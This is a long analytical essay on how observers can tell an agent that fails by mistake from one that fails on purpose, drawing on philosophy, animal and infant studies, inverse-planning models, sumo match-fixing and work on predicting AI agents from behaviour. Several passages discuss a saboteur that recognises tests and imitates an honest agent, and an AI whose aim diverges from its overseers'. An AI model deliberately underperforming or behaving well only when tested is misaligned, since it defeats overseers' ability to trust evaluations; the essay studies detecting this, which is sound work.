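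He thinks people's models of each other are very similar, since they often agree about who is angry or whether drink has made someone less rational. This makes him fairly optimistic about teaching AI systems what people want, a task he describes as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could try to extract the normative assumptions that people already make and give these to an AI system. The system could then use them to interpret anybody, whereas learning one person's aims would help it little with anyone else's.

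A commenter objected that people can misjudge each other. An observer may think someone has one set of values and, after more thought, conclude that she has another, so a system that copied the first judgment would copy the mistake. Armstrong regards the shared assumptions as part of what defines human values, so he asked what it would mean for her to "actually" have the other values. But M's teammates might all take it for a saboteur after seeing only its losses, and they could all be wrong. The definition would have to depend on what people would conclude with more information and time to reflect, which is roughly what the commenter suggested.

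Another commenter thought that people probably understand others by simulating them. If so, the shared assumption may be little more than that other people are human. This is close to the principle of humanity, and it likewise gives an observer little help with an agent that doesn't think as people do. Armstrong also agreed that the assumptions are no easier to extract than people's aims. He hopes to find both by looking at people's internal models, though these may be hard to identify too.

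### Is there a fact to be right about?

Armstrong supposes that the strange agent really does want love, however it acts. Whether this makes sense depends on what an aim is.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner language of thought. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls this "industrial-strength Realism" because it treats beliefs as things in the head, like cells and viruses. If desires are things in the head too, M and D differ because their heads contain different things. They would still differ even if they behaved alike in every possible situation, so an observer who knew only their behaviour would miss the difference.

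Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in a weaker sense. He illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in which random specks partly hide a pattern of five black bars. One could describe a picture by listing every dot, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is often shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the full list. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. We attribute them because doing so lets us predict what people will do without knowing every detail of their brains, and we accept some wrong predictions as noise.

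Two descriptions may work equally well in this sense. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. They usually make the same predictions, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run, the two may predict equally well. If so, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believed. He admits that in the last moments the details would favour Brown, but he argues that both observers had agreed to ignore such details to make prediction easier, which is harder to accept about a suicide than about a dinner order.

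Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. An observer can defend almost any reading by inventing further strange beliefs for the agent, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for wrapped chocolates, but at some point the reading is wrong. Someone who insisted that D was really M would soon run into this problem. When D saw its partner play left and still chose right, they would have to say that D thought it was seeing a trick, and then explain why it thought so every time.

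M and D as first described therefore pose no problem for either side, because they act differently once they see the partner's move. Dennett and Fodor disagree about agents that behave alike in every situation. In another of Dennett's examples, two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but disagree about which program it is running and which of its actions are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. If M and D always behaved alike, he would presumably say the same about whether their losses were mistakes or successes. And if they both played right every time, we could predict everything they did from that rule alone, without mentioning beliefs or aims.

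Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. On this view, calling the player M or D would be two ways of describing one state of mind, as long as each description could be translated into the other without loss. Dennett thinks the comparison is too mild, because rival interpreters like Brown and Jones can make different predictions. The comparison seems to fit M and D better than it fits Ella if M and D never behave differently, since reversing both the belief and the aim turns one description into the other.

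Lewis was less willing to accept a tie. He granted that someone's attitudes can be indeterminate when no interpretation fits all the principles and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. M and D may be such a case if they violate the principle of charity equally. But he did not believe that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this view a credo, and it is a statement of confidence rather than an argument.

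Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that an interpretation should cover all the members of a kind, such as humans, and not just one individual. This requirement could break a tie. He compares this to interpreting a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of a given model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. If the state has a different effect in one defective calculator, it still means this, because that is what it means in calculators of that model.

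An agent could then want to match while always acting as if it wanted to mismatch, as long as it was in the state that is the desire to match in most others of its kind. Armstrong's strange Alice could be human, as long as people like her were rare. If most people's states worked as hers do, the state that makes her act like a money-seeker would be the desire for money. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to. If people's brains differ enough, the relevant kind might include only Karl and possible versions of him. Where the best interpretations still conflict, Lewis suggests that we could accept only what they have in common. For M and D, we would accept only that the player thinks playing right is the best way to get what it wants.

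If two agents really would behave alike in every situation, they would respond in the same way to information and to payment, so a team that cared only about results would have no reason to treat them differently. The difference in their aims would still matter to someone who wanted to give an agent what it wants. If Fodor is right, that person could believe the agent has the opposite aim, and nothing the agent did would reveal the mistake.

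## How do people tell a mistaken partner from an unwilling one?

People usually judge one another's aims without stating the assumptions they rely on. Psychologists have looked for those assumptions by having a partner fail in carefully matched ways and recording how observers react. Many of these experiments need no language, so researchers can run them with apes, monkeys and babies as well as adults.

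### Unwilling or unable

If a man tries to open a box and it opens, an observer who responds sensibly may be responding only to the open box, not to what he was trying to do. Successes therefore reveal little about whether the observer understands aims. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that researchers usually solve this problem by comparing failed attempts, accidents and deliberately unsuccessful attempts that all end the same way.

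In 2004, Call, Hare and colleagues reported a test of this kind with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. A person repeatedly fed a chimpanzee through a transparent panel, but on some trials he gave it nothing. Sometimes he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. The review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that each of these acts had two counterparts in which the food moved and the man looked in much the same way, but he was unable to hand the food over. In one counterpart to teasing, he clumsily dropped the food on its way to the chimpanzee. When he was unwilling rather than unable, the chimpanzees did more to get a response, such as begging and making noise, and they left sooner.

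In 2005, Behne and colleagues found a similar difference in human infants from nine months. Capuchin monkeys also made the distinction when a human withheld the food, but not when rods made the same movements, so they were apparently responding to more than the path of the food.

Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, adapted the test for 15 Tonkean macaques. For about 30 seconds, an experimenter moved a raisin back and forth in front of a feeding hole. In the unwilling condition, the hole was open, but she kept the monkey from taking the raisin. In the unable condition, an assistant had closed the hole with a shutter, and her hand kept hitting the shutter. In a third condition, she seemed distracted, moving a pebble while the raisin lay on the table.

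| Monkey's behaviour | Unwilling | Unable | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grab the object | 34.8% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Time spent threatening the experimenter | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Begging gestures per trial | 1.57 | 2.43 | 4.36 |

The macaques treated the conditions differently, but that doesn't show that they recognised unwillingness. Grabbing at a raisin makes more sense when the hole is open, whatever the experimenter wants. The threats are harder to explain in this way, but they were very rare, taking up 0.48% of a trial, or about a seventh of a second. Canteloup and Meunier think the macaques may have used the experimenter's movements and the physical obstacles to predict whether food was coming.

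Chimpanzees begged more when the person was unwilling, while macaques begged less. Either reaction could make sense, since an animal might protest at a refusal or give up asking. But if researchers would have accepted a difference in either direction as evidence of understanding, we can learn little from the difference alone about what the animals understood.

Canteloup and Meunier also describe an experiment that shows more directly how an observer can use an agent's circumstances. Fourteen-month-old infants watched an adult turn on a light with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants who saw this later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when her hands were occupied. The researchers proposed that infants look for a reason when someone passes up an easier way of doing something. An observer could apply the same reasoning to failure, because a partner's failure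 needs a different explanation if the partner could easily have succeeded.

Children also act on this distinction. *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos* (MacLean and Hare, 2013) reports that when an adult interrupts a shared activity, children are more likely to try to bring him back if he was unable to continue than if he was unwilling. This makes sense in teamwork, because an obstacle may go away but an unwilling partner will probably stop again.

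These experiments test only part of what an observer needs to separate M from D. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates intentions about a current action from prior intentions, which commit an agent to a later one. The unwilling experimenter needs only the first kind, an intention about the raisin in her hand. The badminton players, if they were losing on purpose, also had a plan for the next round, which spectators couldn't see in any one shot. The macaques could see the shutter that stopped the experimenter, but an observer can't see the false belief that stops M.

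### Helpers with false beliefs

In 2009, Buttelmann and colleagues tested whether toddlers take false beliefs into account when they help. An adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box. The adult then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. The 18-month-olds tended to get him the toy from the other box if he had been away during the move, and to help him open the empty box if he had watched the move. The adult did the same thing in both cases, so the toddlers seemed to use what he had seen to infer what he was trying to do.

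Other researchers have since failed to replicate this result, so it is weak evidence for what toddlers can do. The design is still useful because it shows why an observer needs to know what the agent has seen. If a man knows the box is empty and still wants to open it, he must want something other than the toy.

Woo and Spelke studied how toddlers judge mistaken helpers. They showed 15-month-olds a character who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box. The toys changed places while the character was away. When the character returned, one helper opened the box that now held the wanted toy, and another opened the box that used to hold it. The toddlers preferred the helper who opened the box with the wanted toy if the helpers had seen the switch, but preferred the one who opened its old box if they hadn't.

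That second preference is close to the problem of M and D. The toddlers favoured a helper that failed because of a false belief over an agent that helped only because it had the same false belief. In the matching game, this would mean choosing M over the misinformed saboteur, even though the saboteur would bring the team more matches.

In 2013, Hamlin and colleagues reported that ten-month-olds' preference for a helper depended on whether the helper knew what the other character wanted. The researchers also built a computer model that inferred beliefs and aims together, using a method called inverse planning.

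### Inverse planning

Planning starts with an aim and some beliefs and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what an agent did and works back to the aims and beliefs that might have led to it. The observer considers every pair of aim and belief, and scores each one by multiplying how likely it was beforehand by how likely it would be to produce the action:

P(aim, belief | action) ∝ P(aim, belief) × P(action | aim, belief).

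The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer divides each score by their total so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose an observer of the matching game thinks that 90% of players want to match and that 80% know the partner's habits, whatever their aim. The agent then plays right. If agents always choose what they expect to serve their aim best, the calculation is as follows:

| Agent | Probability before | Chance of playing right | Score | Probability after |
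|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to match, correct belief | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| M: wants to match, wrong belief | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 69% |
| D: wants to mismatch, correct belief | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 31% |
| Wants to mismatch, wrong belief | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The observer now thinks M more likely than D, but only because M was already 2.25 times as likely before the agent moved. The moves didn't change that ratio, and a thousand rounds wouldn't either if the agent never revises its belief. An observer who thinks only 5% of players misjudge their partners would see the same moves and give D a probability of 68%. Inverse planning therefore still depends on assumptions. The principles of charity and humanity leave open how to weigh a false belief against a bad aim, and inverse planning requires the observer to choose a prior probability for each.

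Real agents also sometimes choose an action they expect to be worse. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for this by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the value the agent expects from the action. When α is zero the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. In the matching game, M and D each expect 0.9 from right and 0.1 from left, so with α at 5 they both play right about 98% of the time. A loyal player who knows the partner's habits plays right only about 2% of the time. Each time the agent plays right, the odds against it being that loyal player grow by a factor of about 55, but the odds between M and D still don't change.

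The assumption about rationality enters the formula through the range allowed for α. A negative α would describe an agent like D's double, which favours whatever serves its aim worst. Evans and colleagues exclude such agents by letting α run only from random choice to perfect choice. This restriction is reasonable, but they chose it before looking at any behaviour.

### Comparing the model with people

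Evans and colleagues wanted a model that could recognise systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treated all mistakes as random might predict the smoking very well and still infer that the person valued it.

Their model includes false beliefs and a weakness in planning called hyperbolic discounting. An agent with this weakness multiplies the value of a reward at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures how strongly she favours the present. She may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the thirtieth day comes. If she foresees this change, she may try to avoid the temptation; otherwise she makes plans that she later abandons.

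To compare the model with people, Evans and colleagues drew maps of a person walking to lunch. On one map, the walker heads for a vegetarian café but turns off near it and eats at a donut shop, even though another branch is closer to where he started. He might have given in to temptation, not known about the closer branch, or preferred the branch he went to. On the second map, the walker takes a long route to the café. He might be avoiding the donuts, or he might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

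In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the walker had accurate information. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the first map and 40 for the second. People now favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and the model also ranked them higher. In the model, this is because temptation explains the first walk only if the café is worth more than the donuts, but not so much more that the walker would have resisted the donuts. A false belief or a preference for one branch fits a wider range of values.

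For each map, the three kinds of explanation that people ranked highest, out of four, matched the model's top three. This is a fairly loose test, since it only requires the same kind to come last in both rankings. Still, the result shows that people don't automatically take a choice as a sign of what the chooser wants. When they don't know what someone knows, they readily consider that the person may have been misinformed.

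A third experiment tested whether people would infer that someone preferred the option they chose less often. Fifty people saw a walker eat at the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of people thought so. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error of seven points includes an even split. The result is better evidence that people disagreed about the walker's preference than that most of them thought it was the café.

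The walkers were also figures on a map, with no real preferences that anyone could check. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at judging others in simple, familiar situations, and counted the model as successful when it agreed with people's judgments. The researchers recognised the limits of this standard and called for others. One alternative is to give a real person a false belief and see whether observers notice.

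### A false belief in a rescue team

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, used an experiment that did this. Teams of three people searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft, earning points for the victims they treated within 15 minutes. They could leave numbered markers near rooms to tell their teammates what was inside. Each player received a key to the markers, but one player's key was different:

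| Marker | Key for two of the players | Key for the third player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim | Ordinary victims |
| 2 | Ordinary victims | No victim |
| 3 | Critically injured victims | Critically injured victims |

Nobody told the players that their keys might differ, so the third player could try to send teammates to people who needed help and send them away instead. The researchers knew who had the odd key, so they could check whether an observer had identified that player.

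The computer model, ToMCAT, tracked which victims appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then placed. If a player saw a victim and put down marker 1, the model counted that as evidence for the odd key. Players could talk to each other and might stop using their original keys, so the model also allowed for the team having agreed on a shared meaning, though it didn't use what they said.

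Guessing at random would find the right player a third of the time. In tests on 52 missions, the model was right 65% of the time, with a margin of 17 points. On 12 further missions that human observers also judged, the model was right only 41% of the time and the humans 33%. That difference is probably a single mission, with the model getting five right and the humans four. Soares and colleagues describe the model's performance as comparable to that of the humans, who did no better than chance on these missions.

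The scoring was somewhat hard on the human observers. Soares and colleagues combined their answers and counted a mission as wrong if players tied for the most votes. When they counted only high-confidence predictions, which for the humans meant close agreement, the humans did better than the model, though on fewer missions. Still, people who watched most of a mission often couldn't tell which player had the wrong key, even though they knew exactly one player did.

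Some of the model's errors came from behaviour that its designers hadn't expected. One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear. Since there were no victims nearby, the model counted this as evidence of the odd key. In other missions, players hardly used the markers, or placed the wrong one and corrected it straight away.

The model did not include sabotage, and the observers did not have to consider it. But a player with the ordinary key who wanted the team to fail could put marker 1 by rooms with victims and marker 2 by empty ones, exactly as an honest player with the odd key would. These two players are D and M in a more complicated game. In either case, the model could only indicate a false belief, because Soares and colleagues built it to identify who had the false belief and assumed that someone did.

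### An assumption written in by hand

An observer that must consider sabotage needs some idea of how saboteurs behave. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had to supply one in *AutoToM*. Their program answers questions about what characters in stories and videos believe or want. It uses a large language model, a program trained to produce text, to suggest possible beliefs and aims and to estimate how likely the character's behaviour would be under each. It then combines these estimates by inverse planning.

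AutoToM also selects which mental states to include in its model. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. When the program uses only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, it gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh. Adding her action and her aim of making a beautiful bouquet raises this to 97%.

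The program keeps adding mental states or earlier events until its answer is certain enough, with a small penalty for each extra state. This works well for Kavya, but the program cannot check whether a more certain answer is also more accurate. If it were evenly split between M and D, it would fall just short of its threshold and search for something to break the tie. An unjustified assumption about the player would break the tie as well as a good one.

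To guide the language model's estimates, Zhang and colleagues gave it instructions about how agents behave. They wrote that an agent that wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it, while one that wants to hinder is likely to take it away. An agent's statements should match its beliefs if it wants to help and differ from them if it wants to hinder.

Suppose Alice tells Bob that the milk is in the fridge when it is in the cupboard. Under these rules, she may want to help him and believe it is in the fridge, or want to hinder him and know it is in the cupboard. Both explanations fit her statement, so the program would need other evidence to tell which is right, such as whether she saw someone move the milk. This is a sensible way to interpret a simple story.

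The rules fail for a more patient saboteur, who might first tell Bob the truth about the milk so that he trusts her later, when she misleads him about something important. Under the rules, someone who wants to hinder Bob is unlikely to make true statements, so the program would treat each one as evidence that she wants to help. Armstrong's Alice would cause the same problem if she won the early hands of poker to set up Bob's final victory. Because the planner here is a few sentences of English, it is unusually easy to see what the program assumes. People presumably rely on similar rules, but nobody has written them down.

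AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five sets of tests, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the 2024 language model it used for its estimates. On questions about characters' social goals, such as whether someone means to help or hinder, AutoToM scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 57%. These scores measure agreement with the test designers' answers. The designers generated most of the stories by fixed procedures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the tests may contain biases as a result. If characters who hinder others in these stories nearly always do it by saying false things, a program with the same rule will score well even if real saboteurs behave differently.

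### When observers agree

Agreement among observers is useful when they make different mistakes. If one person watching a rescue mission misses a marker that others notice, a vote can correct for this, but not for an assumption that all the observers share. If one of the Minecraft teams had included a saboteur, the observers might all have agreed on which player had the odd key, but they would all have been wrong about why the markers were misleading.

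Shared assumptions about how common each kind of player is have the same effect. If a hundred observers all think that 90% of players want to match and 80% know the partner's habits, each of them will give M a probability of 69% after seeing the agent play right. Their agreement adds nothing to one observer's judgment, because they all combined the same moves with the same starting assumptions.

Those assumptions may be accurate for the people they usually play with, since most teammates want to win. But suppose the agent comes from a tournament where a loss can bring an easier opponent, and half the players want to lose. If 80% still know their partner's habits, M starts with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and D with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Four in five of the players there who always choose right are then failing on purpose. All hundred observers would still take every player who always chooses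 right for an honest partner who had made a mistake.

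## Which changes of circumstance would separate the two?

M and D make the same moves for different reasons. If an observer changes the game, one agent's reason for choosing right may disappear while the other's remains. The tests below assume that an agent does what it expects will serve its aim, so they can't separate D from its double, which wants to match and always picks the worst way of doing so. They also assume that neither agent learns from its results.

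### Four tests

As before, the partner plays left 90% of the time, but M believes the figure is 10%. M values each match at 1, and D values each mismatch at 1.

Showing the agent its partner's move before it chooses would separate the two, because M would always copy the move and D would always do the opposite.

**Paying for success** separates the two, because a large enough bonus for each match changes D's choice but not M's. Here D switches to left once the bonus is greater than 1. D, the saboteur, then wins 90% of rounds while M, the loyal player, keeps losing, so a manager who took a response to bonuses as a sign of goodwill would keep the saboteur.

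Paying the agent 2 for every mismatch would separate the two. M expects playing right to earn 0.9 from matches and 0.1 × 2 from payments, or 1.1 in total, and playing left to earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. M therefore tries to fail by playing left, and matches 90% of the time by mistake. D keeps playing right and collects the payment in nine rounds out of ten.

Replacing the partner with a machine labelled as playing left nine times in ten would separate M from D. M was wrong about its partner but has no false belief about the machine, so it plays left and matches 90% of the time. D also believes the label but plays right.

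These tests should also identify agents that fail for other reasons. One such agent has a stuck left button. Another knows the partner's habits and would like to match, but reaching for the left button costs it 1.2, more than the 1 that a match is worth to it. With payments of 2, the four agents match in these shares of rounds:

| Test | M | D | Stuck button | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
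| Partner's move shown | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Paid for each match | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Paid for each mismatch | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Labelled device | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

M is the only agent that starts succeeding when someone pays it to fail. D is harder to identify, because it acts differently from the low-effort agent only when it can see the partner's move and the partner plays right, which the partner does in one round in ten. In those rounds, the low-effort agent presses right, as it would have anyway, and matches the partner, while D presses left to avoid a match. An observer who suspects sabotage should therefore look closely at rounds in which success would take no effort.

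The bonus test can also miss a saboteur. If the agent keeps playing right, it may be M, or a D that values failure more than the bonus. The test works only if the payments are worth the same to the agent whichever move the partner makes. This is not true of everyone, as Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation showed.

### What one result is worth

Real agents make slips, so a single result can't be conclusive. Suppose the observer thinks M is nine times as likely as D, then shows the agent its partner's move and sees it mismatch anyway. If M would do this 5% of the time and D 95% of the time, the new odds are

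M : D = 9 × 0.05 : 1 × 0.95 = 0.45 : 0.95.

After one round with the move revealed, the probability of D rises from 10% to 0.95 / 1.40, or about 68%. A thousand ordinary rounds could not have produced this change, but there is still about a one in three chance of M.

If M's errors are independent slips, a second mismatch would raise the probability of D to almost 98%. But M might make the same mistake every time, for example because it thinks that the display is a mirror image or that the observer is trying to trick it. If 5% of agents like M have a lasting misunderstanding of this kind and the rest always read the display correctly, the probability of D stays at about two in three after the second mismatch. The labelled device has the same weakness, since an agent that misjudges its partner may also misjudge whoever wrote the label. To check whether the agent is misreading the display, the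 observer could ask it to copy the partner's move onto a separate panel that doesn't affect the score. An M that misreads the display would copy the move wrongly, but D would have no reason to unless it realised what the panel was for.

D might also recognise the test and behave as M would. If it does so half the time, it mismatches in only half of all tests. A mismatch then raises the probability of D from 10% to 53%, instead of to 68%. A match loses much more of its value as evidence, since it now lowers the probability only to 5.5%, instead of to 0.6%. If the agent may know that it is being tested, passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence of its aim than failing it.

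D loses something by pretending to be M, and the observer can increase that loss. D gives up 1 each time it matches a move it can see. It loses 0.8 a round on average by playing left against the labelled device, and the same amount by turning down a bonus of 2. When the observer pays 2 for each mismatch, D has to give up both the failure it wants and the money, and so loses 2.4 a round. Paying for failure is therefore the hardest of these tests to fake, but a D that expects to be thrown off the team if caught might still think faking worthwhile.

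The observer could instead hide the test in ordinary play, for example by letting the agent glimpse the partner's move as if by accident. If D suspects that any glimpse could be a test, it has to match the partner's move every time. The team then benefits from D's caution, but the observer still doesn't know what D wants.

### Wrestlers who needed one more win

Sumo wrestling is a real case where the incentives changed from one bout to the next and the results were public. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, studied about 32,000 bouts between Japan's top wrestlers from January 1989 to January 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 times in a tournament. Those with eight or more wins are sure to rise in the rankings, and those with fewer fall. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for an ordinary win. Duggan and Levitt put the value of each place at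 very roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with a 7–7 record on the last day therefore has much more to gain from winning than an opponent who already has eight wins would give up by losing.

If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win, facing opponents who were not in the same position, won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. This was true even when Duggan and Levitt compared these bouts with others between the same two men. Among wrestlers who could still reach or miss eight wins, the excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 points on day 13, with no clear excess on day 11.

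The opponents may have been losing on purpose, or the wrestlers with more at stake may have been fighting harder. To tell which, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two men met. The wrestler who had needed the win won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, and by the meeting after that, results were back to normal. The drop was clear among wrestlers who had won the crucial bout, while those who had lost it did about as badly at the next meeting as they had before. A promise to return the favour would explain why the winners did worse at the next meeting, but extra effort in the crucial bout would not. Duggan and Levitt estimate that these later losses made up for about two-thirds of the extra wins, so they think the opponents must have been compensated in other ways too. Cash was rumoured, but they had no evidence of it.

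Other changes in circumstances also helped to test the effort explanation:

- In three tournaments held around the time of widely reported allegations of match-fixing, the extra wins disappeared. A wrestler who was only trying harder would have had no reason to stop because reporters were watching. Three tournaments is a small sample, however, and in one of the three versions of the analysis the change was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
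- The extra wins also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize. Duggan and Levitt take this to mean that such opponents were unwilling to lose on purpose, but an opponent with a prize to win would also try harder, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.
- Wrestlers did better in crucial bouts if other members of their training stable had also done well in crucial bouts against the opponent's stable, and the measure counted wins on both sides. This suggests that stables exchanged favours. If one stable had simply found a good technique for beating the other, success in one direction should have gone with failure in the other.
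- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the one who needed the win won 26 points more often than usual. When either man was supposedly honest, there was no statistically significant excess. The honest wrestlers had just as much reason to fight hard for an eighth win, so their results are strong evidence against effort as the main explanation.

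Duggan and Levitt also considered whether a wrestler might lose out of sympathy for an opponent who needed the win more. They thought this unlikely because a loss cost roughly $10,000. A wrestler who lost for this reason would not be corrupt, but he would still be failing on purpose, as Alice would be if she let Bob win at poker.

They did not test whether the losers had misjudged their opponents. If a wrestler generally misunderstood how an opponent fights, he would lose to him throughout a tournament, not mainly when the opponent needs an eighth win. He could repeatedly underestimate how hard a desperate opponent will fight, but this wouldn't explain why he did unusually well when they next met, or why he stopped making that mistake when the press took an interest.

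The evidence of deliberate losing is much stronger for these last-day bouts as a group than for any single bout. If deliberate losses account for all the extra wins, about half of the bouts were fixed. The other half would be roughly even, so the wrestler who needed the win would get it in 75% of all the bouts, and two-thirds of his wins would be fixed. A spectator who accused everyone who lost to such a wrestler of losing on purpose would be wrong about one in three.

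Later events supported the main conclusion. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, found the same pattern in the earlier period and a weaker one from 2000 to January 2011. In February 2011, text messages confiscated by police showed that a number of wrestlers had been fixing bouts. The sumo association held 23 people responsible, and most of them had to leave the sport. Hori and Iwamoto could no longer detect extra wins from the next tournament, in May 2011, onward. They also found that the punished wrestlers had, on average, shown more signs of fixing than the rest, though this didn't prove that the rest were honest.

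Hori and Iwamoto also looked at trainees, who fight seven bouts in a tournament. The fourth win matters most to them, but trainees who needed it did not win unusually often. If effort explained the pattern among the top wrestlers, we might expect some of it among trainees too, although they have less to gain. Hori and Iwamoto attribute the difference to trainees having little money to buy a win and being unlikely to meet the same opponent soon enough to return one.

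The disappearance of the pattern has the same weakness as a passed test. Hori and Iwamoto warn that their data can't show whether wrestlers stopped fixing bouts or got better at hiding it. A wrestler who knows that analysts are checking bouts between men with seven and eight wins can arrange his losses for earlier in the tournament or return favours after a longer delay.

### How far past behaviour predicts a response

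We could work out what M and D would do in the four tests because we had decided what each believed. An observer usually has to predict an agent's response from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well this can work under favourable conditions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's aim, that the agent chooses whatever it expects to serve this aim best, and that it has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the situations where the observer has seen it. Even then, the agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it would do after an intervention, which is a change someone makes to the situation from outside.

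In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. Its aim is for the patient to get better. The outcome also depends on blood pressure and on hidden differences between patients, who come in five equally common types. The system has learned that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so it chooses B.

Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a particular level. Two of the five types have blood pressure at this level already, so the system knows how they respond to A and B. It has never seen the other three types with blood pressure at this level. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that agree on everything the system has seen but disagree about these three types:

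| Situation | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first set | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second set | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which beliefs the system has, so they can't predict its choice. More observations of ordinary patients wouldn't help, because both sets of beliefs predict the same results for them.

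Behaviour does put limits on what the system could believe. Of the two familiar types, B works for both and A for only one, which gives B an advantage of one patient in five, or 0.2. The three unfamiliar types make up 0.6 of all patients. At worst for B, the system believes that A would cure all of them and B none, and at best the reverse. In the system's view, B's advantage must therefore lie between

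0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Without any observations, B's overall advantage could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The observer has narrowed that range, but it still includes zero, so either choice remains possible. If the unfamiliar patients had made up less than 0.2 of the total and B's known advantage had stayed the same, the whole range would have been above zero and the observer could have predicted B with certainty. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new situation resembles those the agent has already met. Seeing the agent in several different environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out if the agent knows only that something about its situation has changed, and not how.

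They also consider an observer who isn't sure of the agent's aim. Suppose the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. The lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the limit falls to −1, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice. Someone trying to separate M from D is in nearly the same position, since they don't know whether the agent wants success or its opposite.

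The same difficulty affects the labelled device. We assumed that M would drop its false belief when a machine replaced the partner. But M might believe that the partner favours right because of something in the room or a rule it has misunderstood, and expect the machine to be affected too. It would then ignore the label and keep losing, like D. Its earlier play could not show which of these beliefs it had, because all of them led it to play right.

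### Reading beliefs when the aim is known

Observers can learn much more if they see an agent respond to many interventions than if they must predict its response to a new one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well across a large enough range of interventions must have learned how the relevant parts of its environment affect each other. An observer who knows the agent's aim can work out this causal model from its choices.

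Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works. The observer varies the chance of this factor, tells the agent each new value, and notes the value at which the agent switches treatments. At that value, the agent must expect the two treatments to do equally well, which gives the observer an equation for the agent's beliefs.

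The method also works in the matching game. Suppose the observer tells the agent that, with probability α, a machine that always plays left will take the partner's place. If the agent thinks that the partner plays left with probability *p*, it expects a left move with probability α + (1 − α)*p*. An agent that wants to match switches from right to left when this reaches one half. M switches when α is 4/9, and solving

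4/9 + (5/9)*p* = 1/2

gives *p* = 0.1, which is M's false belief. D never switches in this test, because a greater chance of left only gives it more reason to play right. If the machine always plays right instead, M never switches and D does, again when α is 4/9. If the observer knows that D wants to mismatch, the equation (5/9)*p* = 1/2 gives D's correct belief of 0.9.

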